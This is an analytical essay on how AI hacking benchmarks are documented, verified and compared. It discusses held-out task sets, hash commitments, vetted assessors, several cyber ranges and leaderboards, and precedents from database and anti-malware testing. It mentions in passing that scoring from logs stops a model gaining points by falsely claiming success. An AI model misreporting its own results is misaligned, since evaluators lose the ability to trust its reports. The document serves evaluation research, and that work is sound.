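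Metadata doesn't show what a task looks like, so a builder can publish a few synthetic samples with the same format and scoring as the secret tasks but different content. The samples let readers see how much help the prompt gives and whether the scoring rule makes sense. They are weak evidence about difficulty and quality, because a builder will take more care over public tasks. Publishing several models' scores on both sets would help readers compare them. If models average 70% on the samples and 30% on the secret tasks, the samples are too easy to be representative.

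### A public set and a private set

A builder can also release some of the real tasks and keep the rest private. ISED recommends this because the private tasks serve as a control. Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 public tasks and 55% on 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With 40 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence of a real difference.

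A higher score on the public tasks than on the private ones points to contamination or tuning only if the two sets are equally hard. A builder can make this likely by assigning tasks to the sets at random. If an older model, trained before the public tasks came out, scores about the same on both sets, the private tasks are probably no harder, and the newer model has probably benefited from seeing the public ones.

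Pairing a public task set with a private one also helps outsiders find mistakes. If the same program scores both sets, a scoring fault they find in the public set probably affects the private set too. They would still miss a fault in a single private task.

ISED describes what share of tasks to withhold as an open question. Developers can use released tasks to generate similar ones for training, so ISED suggests that a builder has to withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially. It also suggests that impartial third parties are well placed to hold the private set.

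The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, does something similar for ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark unrelated to security. It certifies scores on hidden datasets and has appointed an independent academic panel to audit its process. The test code is open source, and for public testing the foundation publishes the model's outputs, costs and score on each task. Five leading AI companies sponsor the foundation, so it has financial ties to developers whose models it may test. The panel is a reasonable safeguard if it can publish criticism.

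### Committing to the tasks in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a builder prove later that it did not change the tasks after seeing the results. The builder adds a long random number to the task files and runs both through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 64 characters. It publishes this string before the test. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the tasks, but changing a single character in the files would change the string. When the builder retires the tasks, it releases them with the random number, and anyone can recompute the string and compare.

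The random number matters most when the secret is short. If a government published only the hash of a 50% danger threshold, without adding a random number, an outsider could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which result matched.

A commitment shows that the files existed in this form when the builder published the string. It doesn't show that the tasks were good, that they had not leaked, or that the tester used them. A dishonest builder could also commit to three versions of a benchmark and later reveal only the most flattering one. Registering a single commitment and the test plan with an outside body would prevent this.

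Someone also has to see the files eventually to check them against the commitment. For example, the NSA could publish a commitment to its classified threshold, which would stop it from secretly changing the threshold for a particular company. But if the threshold stayed classified, only an auditor with clearance could confirm the agency had kept to it.

### Vetted assessors

An assessor can visit the builder, or connect to a controlled machine, and examine the test without taking a copy. The assessor can run the reference solutions, try to reach the internet from the range, read transcripts and compare the published results with the logs. Of these arrangements, a visit gives outsiders the best chance of finding a faulty scoring rule or an open network connection.

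The assessor should choose which tasks to inspect. Suppose 4 of 40 tasks are broken. An assessor who opens 10 at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one, and one who opens 20 has about a 95% chance. If the builder picks the 10, the assessor may find none. A separate commitment to each task makes random selection more convincing, because the builder can't repair a task after learning the assessor has chosen it.

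An assessor who holds the images of a cyber range, or can use a powerful model with its safeguards off, becomes a target for thieves. Small firms and universities may also have weaker security than the developer. Supervised visits and read-only access reduce this risk, but they can stop assessors from using their own tools, for example to rerun the test with another harness, which may limit what they learn.

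The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that vetted assessors examine the classified US benchmark. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profits that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers because their agreements restrict outside work. The agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

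The federation accepts that assessors would add time and expense, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. As a rough illustration, a six-week audit by four people would take 960 hours and cost $240,000 at $250 an hour. Reviewing every model would use up part of the 30 days that the government has before a developer shares the model with its partners, but auditing the benchmark once per version need not delay any release.

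The proposal's main weakness is that the centres are independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so an assessor that criticised the benchmark would be criticising part of its own funder. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also produced the intrusion-detection data in which outsiders found an accidental pattern. Assessors with clearance would still be clearly better than no outside check, especially if they could publish an unclassified summary of the defects.

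### Two evaluators, one model

Two institutes can test the same models separately without showing each other their tasks. Agreement between them suggests that the result does not depend on a quirk of one test. If each test had a 10% chance of ranking two models in the wrong order, and the errors were independent, both would get the order wrong 1% of the time.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on the UK institute's newest range, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra stronger, because it exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. Because the two tests agree, an outsider can be fairly confident that GPT-6 Astra is the better attacker without seeing any tasks from either test.

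This agreement is about the order of the models and is only weak evidence of the size of the gap between them. The errors may also not be independent. The same outside firm built the tests in all four of Anthropic's network incidents, and two institutes that bought ranges from one supplier could share a fault.

Benchmark results are harder to interpret when they disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on SRE-Bench, but in the web-hacking test BB Arena, Opus 5 solved 22 of 100 labs and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. The models may have different strengths, or the harnesses and budgets may have favoured different models, and outsiders can't rerun either test to find out.

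### Four published tests compared

The open benchmark CyberGym gives a model the description of a past vulnerability and asks for an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if it does not also occur in the patched version. Because the tasks are public, Epoch AI could see another weakness besides the vague descriptions mentioned earlier. The prompt is not very clear that the model must use the described vulnerability, so a model may trigger a different crash and fail.

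The UK AI Security Institute reported results from Zero Energy, its newest cyber range, on 1 December 2026, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report. The range simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research, with separate Windows systems for corporate, management and research work. The model starts on an attacker's machine with no accounts and has to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. The builders did not plant a route for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

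The consulting firm Booz Allen published its Cyber Weapon Index in September. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tests 18 models on finding flaws in compiled software and on attacking a Windows network, with and without a stolen account. The index is the average of the scores on these two parts. Booz Allen scored the network attack from traffic records, security logs and other evidence, so a model could not gain points by falsely claiming success.

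BB Arena is a public leaderboard for 100 private web-hacking exercises, or labs. Each lab has four stages, and a model must complete all four to solve the lab. A stage counts as complete if the lab's checking program detects the action and the model's transcript contains a proof specific to that copy of the lab.

The table shows how the tests score on ten items from the longer disclosure list. The scores are based on Epoch AI's description of CyberGym, Zorz's summary of the Zero Energy report, Booz Allen's report and BB Arena's home page. "Unclear" means that the shorter account doesn't give enough information to score the item. AISI and BB Arena also publish longer descriptions of their methods.

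| Item | CyberGym | Zero Energy | Cyber Weapon Index | BB Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes: 1,507 past vulnerabilities | Yes: three groups of Windows systems | Partly: a Windows network of unstated size | Partly: 100 web labs |
| Starting information | Yes: description of the flaw | Yes: no accounts or hints | Yes: with and without a stolen account | Yes: no source code or hints |
| Defences | Not relevant | Yes: automated protection, no human defenders | Partly: "defended" | Unclear |
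| Internet access | Tester decides | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Known defects | Yes: outsiders found some | Yes: AISI lists several | No | Unclear |
| Success condition | Yes | Yes | Partly: stages, but not their weights | Yes |
| Attempts | Tester decides | Partly: "every completed run" | Partly: repeated, number missing | Yes: one, plus a retry |
| Time, tokens or cost | Tester decides | Yes | No | Yes |
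| Harness | Tester decides | Unclear | Yes: command line only | Partly: the same for every model |
| Tasks open to inspection | Yes | No | No | No |

A report on a closed test can disclose more about the test's conditions than a report on an open one. CyberGym lets anyone inspect the tasks, but each tester chooses the harness, the budget and the network access, so two CyberGym scores are comparable only if both testers report those choices. The Zero Energy account describes conditions that an outsider could not have discovered, including a fault in the range's router. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore good evidence about attacks from inside the network, but much weaker evidence about breaking in from outside.

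AISI also cautions that the range had no security staff to respond to an attack, and that the builders had switched off a set of Windows protections that did not work well with their virtual machines. Someone who runs a company network can compare these conditions with their own. If all three OpenAI models attacked the same version of the range, the fault and the missing protections matter less for ranking the models than for judging how dangerous they are.

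Booz Allen's report leaves readers to guess more. Claude Mythos took control of the network in every attempt with a stolen account, and also succeeded without one, yet it scored 86 on that half of the index. The report doesn't give the weights of the stages, so readers can't tell where the model lost the other 14 points. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) was puzzled that the text credited fewer models with a full success than the charts seemed to show, and concluded that a model had to succeed reliably to get full marks. Sanabria also assumed that the network had no security controls or active defenders, although Booz Allen calls it "defended". The report mentions intrusion-detection sensors but doesn't explain whether anything could block an attack.

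The index gives all 18 models the same conditions, so its large gaps probably reflect real differences in what the models can do with only a command line. Those gaps may not last once attackers add better software. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the 15th-place model, which had scored 13 to the leader's 80, matched the leader after Booz Allen gave it an attack harness. If this is right, the harness had a far larger effect than the 12 to 24 points found in the studies of GPT-5, but Booz Allen gives no score or number of runs for the model with the harness.

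Booz Allen (2026) launched the index together with a product that defends against AI attackers. The company benefits if its customers find the scores alarming, though this doesn't make the scores wrong.

BB Arena allows the fairest comparison of many models, because they share a harness and the operator publishes first attempts separately. Readers can therefore choose whether to count the retry. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved the most labs on the first attempt, with 17, while Opus 5 leads after the retry, with 22 to DeepSeek's 21. That one-lab difference is too small to mean anything, but Opus 5 cost $41.97 per solved lab, compared with $1.59 for DeepSeek.

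The ranking omits 11 configurations because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten labs. It therefore covers only models that rarely refuse, and excludes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. BB Arena also offers labs for training AI systems. Even if the test labs stayed secret, a developer could buy training labs and train its models on material by the same authors. The leaderboard does not show such purchases.

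Scores from different tests can't be compared directly because they measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12% of BB Arena's labs, scored 46 on the first edition of the Cyber Weapon Index and never completed Zero Energy. It is the only model in both BB Arena's ranking and the first edition of the Index, so outsiders can't check whether the two tests would put models in the same order. Testing two or three more models on both would make this check possible without revealing any tasks. Sanabria's account of the Index's second edition allows one such check. GPT-6 Astra got full marks for the network attack, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not completed in the first edition, and AISI also found GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

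### What Epoch AI could infer about Claude Mythos Preview

In June 2026, Epoch AI tried to settle a public argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. It combined results from about 15 benchmarks, many of them closed, into a single index, taking some scores from system cards and reading others off AISI's charts. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is more certain than its lead over GPT-5.5.

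Epoch AI also traced part of the argument to two versions of Mythos Preview that shared a name. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. People who cited the early results were right about the version they had in mind.

Partial disclosure was enough for Epoch AI to judge that the improvement in writing exploits was large, but not enough to support a conclusion about finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. The increase might reflect a better model or much more searching. Publishing how many flaws Mythos Preview and an older model each found in the same code, on the same budget, would help separate these explanations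 without revealing the flaws.

Filling other gaps would have been just as harmless. AISI did not give the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed on the industrial range, so Epoch AI could not add that result to its index. Epoch AI also left out some of Anthropic's exploit results, partly because it did not know the highest achievable score. OpenAI changed the set-up of its capture-the-flag test between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI had to treat the results as two separate benchmarks.

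ExploitBench published the individual runs of most models, so Epoch AI could apply its own scoring rule to them. For the April version of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI had only the average for each vulnerability. Those averages were enough for the index, but they don't show whether the model made steady partial progress or alternated between complete success and failure.

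## Whether documentation standards are followed and used

Epoch AI's staff knew which details they needed and asked developers for some of them. A documentation standard should help readers who can't do that, but it can fail if testers leave fields blank or readers ignore the completed ones. Researchers have counted blank fields several times but have hardly studied whether readers use the completed ones.

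### The Evaluation Cards audit

In June 2026 Reuel and colleagues used the software behind Evaluation Cards to count blank fields across 101,955 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations and reached the database through exports from testing tools, automated copying of leaderboards, and direct submissions by volunteers. The software matched different names for the same model, benchmark and metric, which left 50,461 distinct combinations of the three.

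For each combination, the software checked whether the record included the basic settings for a rerun, namely the temperature and maximum output length. For tests of agents, these settings also included the harness, an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The software separately counted how many of 28 documentation fields were filled in for each benchmark, including its goal, scoring rule and known limitations.

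| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Lacking the maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Lacking the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent tests lacking an evaluation plan and run limits | 100% |
| Basic settings filled in by developers, on 180 pairs of model and benchmark that third parties also reported | 0.0% |
| Basic settings filled in by third parties, on the same 180 pairs | 16.6% |
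| Documentation fields filled for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Groups with several reporters whose scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range | 94 of 181 |

Third parties reported more of the basic settings than developers did, but still left out about five-sixths of them. Readers also rarely have a second score to compare, because only one party reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

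### What the software can miss

These figures describe a database, which can lack facts published elsewhere. If a developer gives the temperature in an appendix to a system card, and whoever copies the score leaves it out, the software counts the temperature as missing. The 0.0% therefore shows that the settings are missing from the database where readers compare scores, but it doesn't prove that developers never publish them.

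A rate of exactly 100% for agent tests also looks suspicious, because some testers do publish their limits. For example, Dhakal and colleagues reported a limit of $0.75 per task for their web hacking tests. Reuel and colleagues list the fields that their software takes from the results database, and none of them covers an evaluation plan or run limits, so the software may have had no way to find this information.

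The median of 10.7%, or about three of 28 fields, has a similar weakness. Most of the documentation comes from benchmark cards that another program writes, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks that testers have used on GPT-5, those with a card have 93% of their fields filled and those without have 11%. The median benchmark has no card, so its low score mainly shows that the program has not yet written one. The 93% may overstate how well those benchmarks are documented, because the program checks that an entry is accurate but not that it is complete, so a "limitations" field counts as filled even if it omits the most serious limitation.

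The two basic settings are also a poor guide to whether someone could rerun a security test. OpenAI doesn't let users choose GPT-5's temperature, so omitting it hardly matters. None of the listed settings describes the environment.

Mistakes in matching names affect the comparison of scores. In samples of 200 names, the software correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent, it would get all three right only about 66% of the time. The database has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but Meta released that model in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. The figure of 94 in 181 also covers only groups in which several organisations reported the same metric. Of all the pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, only 7.2% had scores that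 far apart, presumably because most of those pairs had no metric in common.

The audit covers security along with mathematics, law, medicine and many other subjects. Cybench and CyberGym are in the database, but Reuel and colleagues don't report separate results for security benchmarks, so the documentation of those benchmarks may be better or worse than these averages.

Despite these problems, the audit is good evidence that someone who looks up a score in a public collection usually can't see how the tester obtained it. It can't show whether documentation standards help, because it covers only one point in time. Later figures may not be comparable with it, because Reuel and colleagues now ask developers on their website for more settings than the paper counted, including the reasoning budget, the harness version and the number of attempts. The new list is better for security tests, but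 a result that passed the June check could fail the new one.

### Grades for model reports

A person who reads a whole report can find details that a database misses. Reed and colleagues read the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and graded each chemical and biological benchmark in them against STREAM. Two analysts usually graded each benchmark separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could comment on the grades. This appears to be the only published grading of real reports that compares developers.

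For its best-documented benchmark, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic and five of 19 for Google DeepMind. Coverage also varied within a report, with OpenAI meeting only eight of 22 criteria for another of its benchmarks. Reed and colleagues compared 23 criteria across the reports and found that 16 were at least partly met by at least one company. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already published.

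None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left these items out because they feared helping attackers or rivals, or because they didn't think of them. A standard would help developers who overlooked the items but would do little about those who chose to withhold them.

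One of their examples shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, suggesting no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. On the version that the test's builders later recommended, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers who knew that OpenAI had used the easier format would have had reason to doubt that the models were equal.

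All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the grades are a baseline and don't measure the standard's effect. To measure it, someone would have to grade newer reports the same way. The grades also can't be used to judge cyber sections.

### Rankings of companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

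Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. But six companies that were in both editions also lost points, from two for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. The stricter indicators may explain some of those losses, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

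The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, is more useful evidence about standards. In 2023 the team scored companies on what they had already published. In 2024 it asked them to submit reports that addressed each indicator, and 14 did. On average, each made new information public on 16.6 indicators. This suggests that companies will disclose more if someone asks for specific facts and publishes a ranking. However, most of the new information concerned data workers, computing power and usage policies, none of which helps a reader interpret a benchmark score.

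Only about nine of the current indicators concern evaluations, and none covers test environments. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results but rarely give enough detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Companies that had signed the EU code of practice scored slightly higher, but mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. They may also have been more open before they signed.

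The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives some of the same companies much better marks. It commends OpenAI for strong external testing and Anthropic for solid evaluations of some dangerous capabilities. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic led the information-sharing category with a B+. In the transparency index, Anthropic is in a middle group that averages 36 out of 100. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Seven experts assigned the letter grades by judging each company as a whole, while the transparency index counts individual disclosures, so a company can publish far more than its rivals and still miss most of the 100 indicators.

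### Earlier studies of benchmarks and model cards

Incomplete documentation is an old problem. *BetterBench* (2024), a study led by Anka Reuel, scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most of the benchmarks' developers had not reported statistical significance or supplied scripts that made results easy to replicate.

In 2024, about five years after Mitchell and colleagues presented the idea of model cards, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. About 44% of the models on the site had a card, and these models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section on about 74% of the cards, but the evaluation section on only about 15%.

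The low figure for evaluation may partly reflect the extra tests that section requires, whereas developers who have just trained a model already know how they trained it. A high average completion rate for benchmark cards could likewise hide gaps in the fields that take the most effort, such as the human baseline.

### Database benchmarks and full disclosure

In the 1980s, suppliers of database systems advertised impressive speeds from tests they had designed themselves. According to Nambiar, the growth of this "benchmarketing" led to the creation of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988. The council is a non-profit made up mainly of hardware and software suppliers. It defines standard workloads, such as a stream of small bank transactions, and sets the rules for publishing results.

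The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, required suppliers to disclose all their test data in a full disclosure report, according to the TPC's history of its first ten years. It also barred suppliers from quoting a peak speed that a system could not sustain. Results included a price as well as a speed. The first result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second at $25,500 for each transaction per second. The specification for a later benchmark, TPC-C, devotes 11 pages to the disclosure report and has a separate clause on audits, according to the TPC's contents list for it. One supplier's report, filed with the TPC, identifies the exact version of the specification it followed, a detail that many scores on hacking benchmarks still lack.

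The council also checked the reports it required. TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* sets out the procedure for TPC-D, a benchmark of complex business queries. A council-certified auditor had to review each result, and the supplier had to file the full report before announcing the result. For the next 60 days, any member company could challenge it. A technical board handled the challenges, and the members confirmed its decisions. The TPC also owns the trademarks on the benchmarks' names, so it has some control over who can advertise a score under them.

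Competitors were probably the most effective part of this system, because they had the expertise to understand a long technical report and a commercial reason to look for mistakes in it. AI companies have the same expertise and motive, but no common body gives them a formal way to challenge a rival's hacking score.

Suppliers complied, publishing TPC-A results for 115 systems within four years, and about 300 results in total. This is strong evidence that companies will complete a demanding report if they can't otherwise advertise a score that customers want. It is weaker evidence that customers bought better systems, because nobody seems to have compared the purchases of people who read the reports with those of people who didn't.

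Disclosure reports helped outsiders see how suppliers tuned their products to the tests, but did not stop the tuning. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules. The council then banned such "benchmark specials", but suppliers later found a way to store the answers to TPC-D's queries in advance, which made the results much less informative. In 1999 the council had to replace TPC-D with two benchmarks, one of which did not allow this.

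The rules also depended on suppliers wanting to take part. Suppliers run the tests themselves, as The Register's *Here at last* (2015) notes, and many database licences forbid customers to publish their own results without permission. If no supplier expects to gain from a benchmark, there are no results to disclose. No supplier published official results on TPC-DS, a newer benchmark for large data systems, until 2018, several years after its release.

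### Anti-malware tests and the NSS Labs lawsuit

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a closer precedent, because its members test security products. Antivirus companies and testing laboratories founded it in 2008, after years of arguments about unfair tests. In May 2018 its members adopted a testing protocol. A laboratory has to notify the companies whose products it will test and publish a plan that describes the test's method, its schedule and who is paying for it. Companies that choose to participate can check how the laboratory has configured their product and dispute results before publication. AMTSO then checks whether the laboratory followed the protocol, but not whether the scores are right.

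AMTSO had no legal power to impose the protocol, but NSS Labs, a testing company and AMTSO member, argued that it was compulsory in practice. In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three security companies, CrowdStrike, ESET and Symantec, under US competition law. It alleged that the companies had agreed to boycott laboratories that did not follow the protocol, and that they used their licence terms to block independent tests. It also complained that software companies outnumbered laboratories in AMTSO and could outvote them, and that advance notice would let a company prepare its product for the test. AMTSO rejected the allegations and described the protocol as voluntary.

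The US Department of Justice intervened in June 2019 on a narrower point. American law gives standards bodies some protection from competition claims if they balance the interests of the people affected, and the department argued that the court should not simply assume AMTSO met this condition. NSS Labs dropped the case that December, before trial, so no court decided whether companies may jointly favour laboratories that follow a documentation standard. NSS Labs closed the following year.

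A separate dispute between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike shows why companies wanted the protocol. In 2017 NSS Labs published a poor rating for CrowdStrike's product. When the two settled in May 2019, NSS Labs acknowledged that its test was incomplete, that it had not properly configured the product with its prevention features on, and that the results were inaccurate. A company that could check the configuration before the test would probably have caught this mistake.

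NSS Labs was also right that advance notice can spoil a test. If a company knows only which features will be on, it can correct a configuration error, but if it also knows the attacks or the exact dates, it can prepare for them. An AI evaluator could let a developer check the model version, safeguards and harness settings before a hacking test without revealing the tasks. If the developers of the tested models write the rules together, outsiders will have the same reason to distrust those rules as NSS Labs had.

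Several well-known laboratories, including AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs, have since run tests under the protocol, and AMTSO publishes its decisions on whether they complied. Readers can therefore compare a finished test with the plan the laboratory wrote beforehand. This improves the documentation, but it doesn't show that the tests have become more accurate or that customers choose better products.

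### Whether readers decide better

Most of the direct evidence about readers is opinion. Reuel and colleagues interviewed about a dozen people who run evaluations or use them in policy work, and showed them Evaluation Cards. One called the time the cards saved "huge", and others were also positive. But the researchers recruited participants through their own networks and did not test whether anyone reached a better conclusion with the cards than without them. They plan a more systematic study.

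For *More than Marketing?* (2025), Amelia Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. Academics generally considered public benchmarks a reasonable measure of research progress, but people who worked on products or policy often found them inadequate for important decisions. Better documentation would help if these people distrust scores because they don't know the test conditions, but not much if they think the tests are irrelevant to their work.

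Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately afterwards. The cards seem to have influenced which models people chose, but the researchers could not tell whether those models suited them better. A card can make a model look more professional even to someone who doesn't read it.

Karen Boyd (2021) came closer to measuring the quality of decisions by asking 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, the document that Gebru and colleagues had proposed. They opened it, and mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. This is encouraging because they used the document even though they had other work to do. However, the study was small, and noticing a problem in a dataset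 is different from comparing two scores on a hacking benchmark.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with security benchmarks, although it would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give security buyers two scores that look comparable but come from different conditions, such as the 54% and 100% that Anthropic and OpenAI reported on ExploitBench. Half of the buyers would also receive run reports that state how each company counted its attempts. All the buyers would then say whether the scores show that one model is better. If 30% of buyers answered correctly without the reports and 60% with them, a study with about 42 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study should also include pairs of scores that are comparable, to check whether the reports help buyers judge comparisons or just make them distrust all of them.
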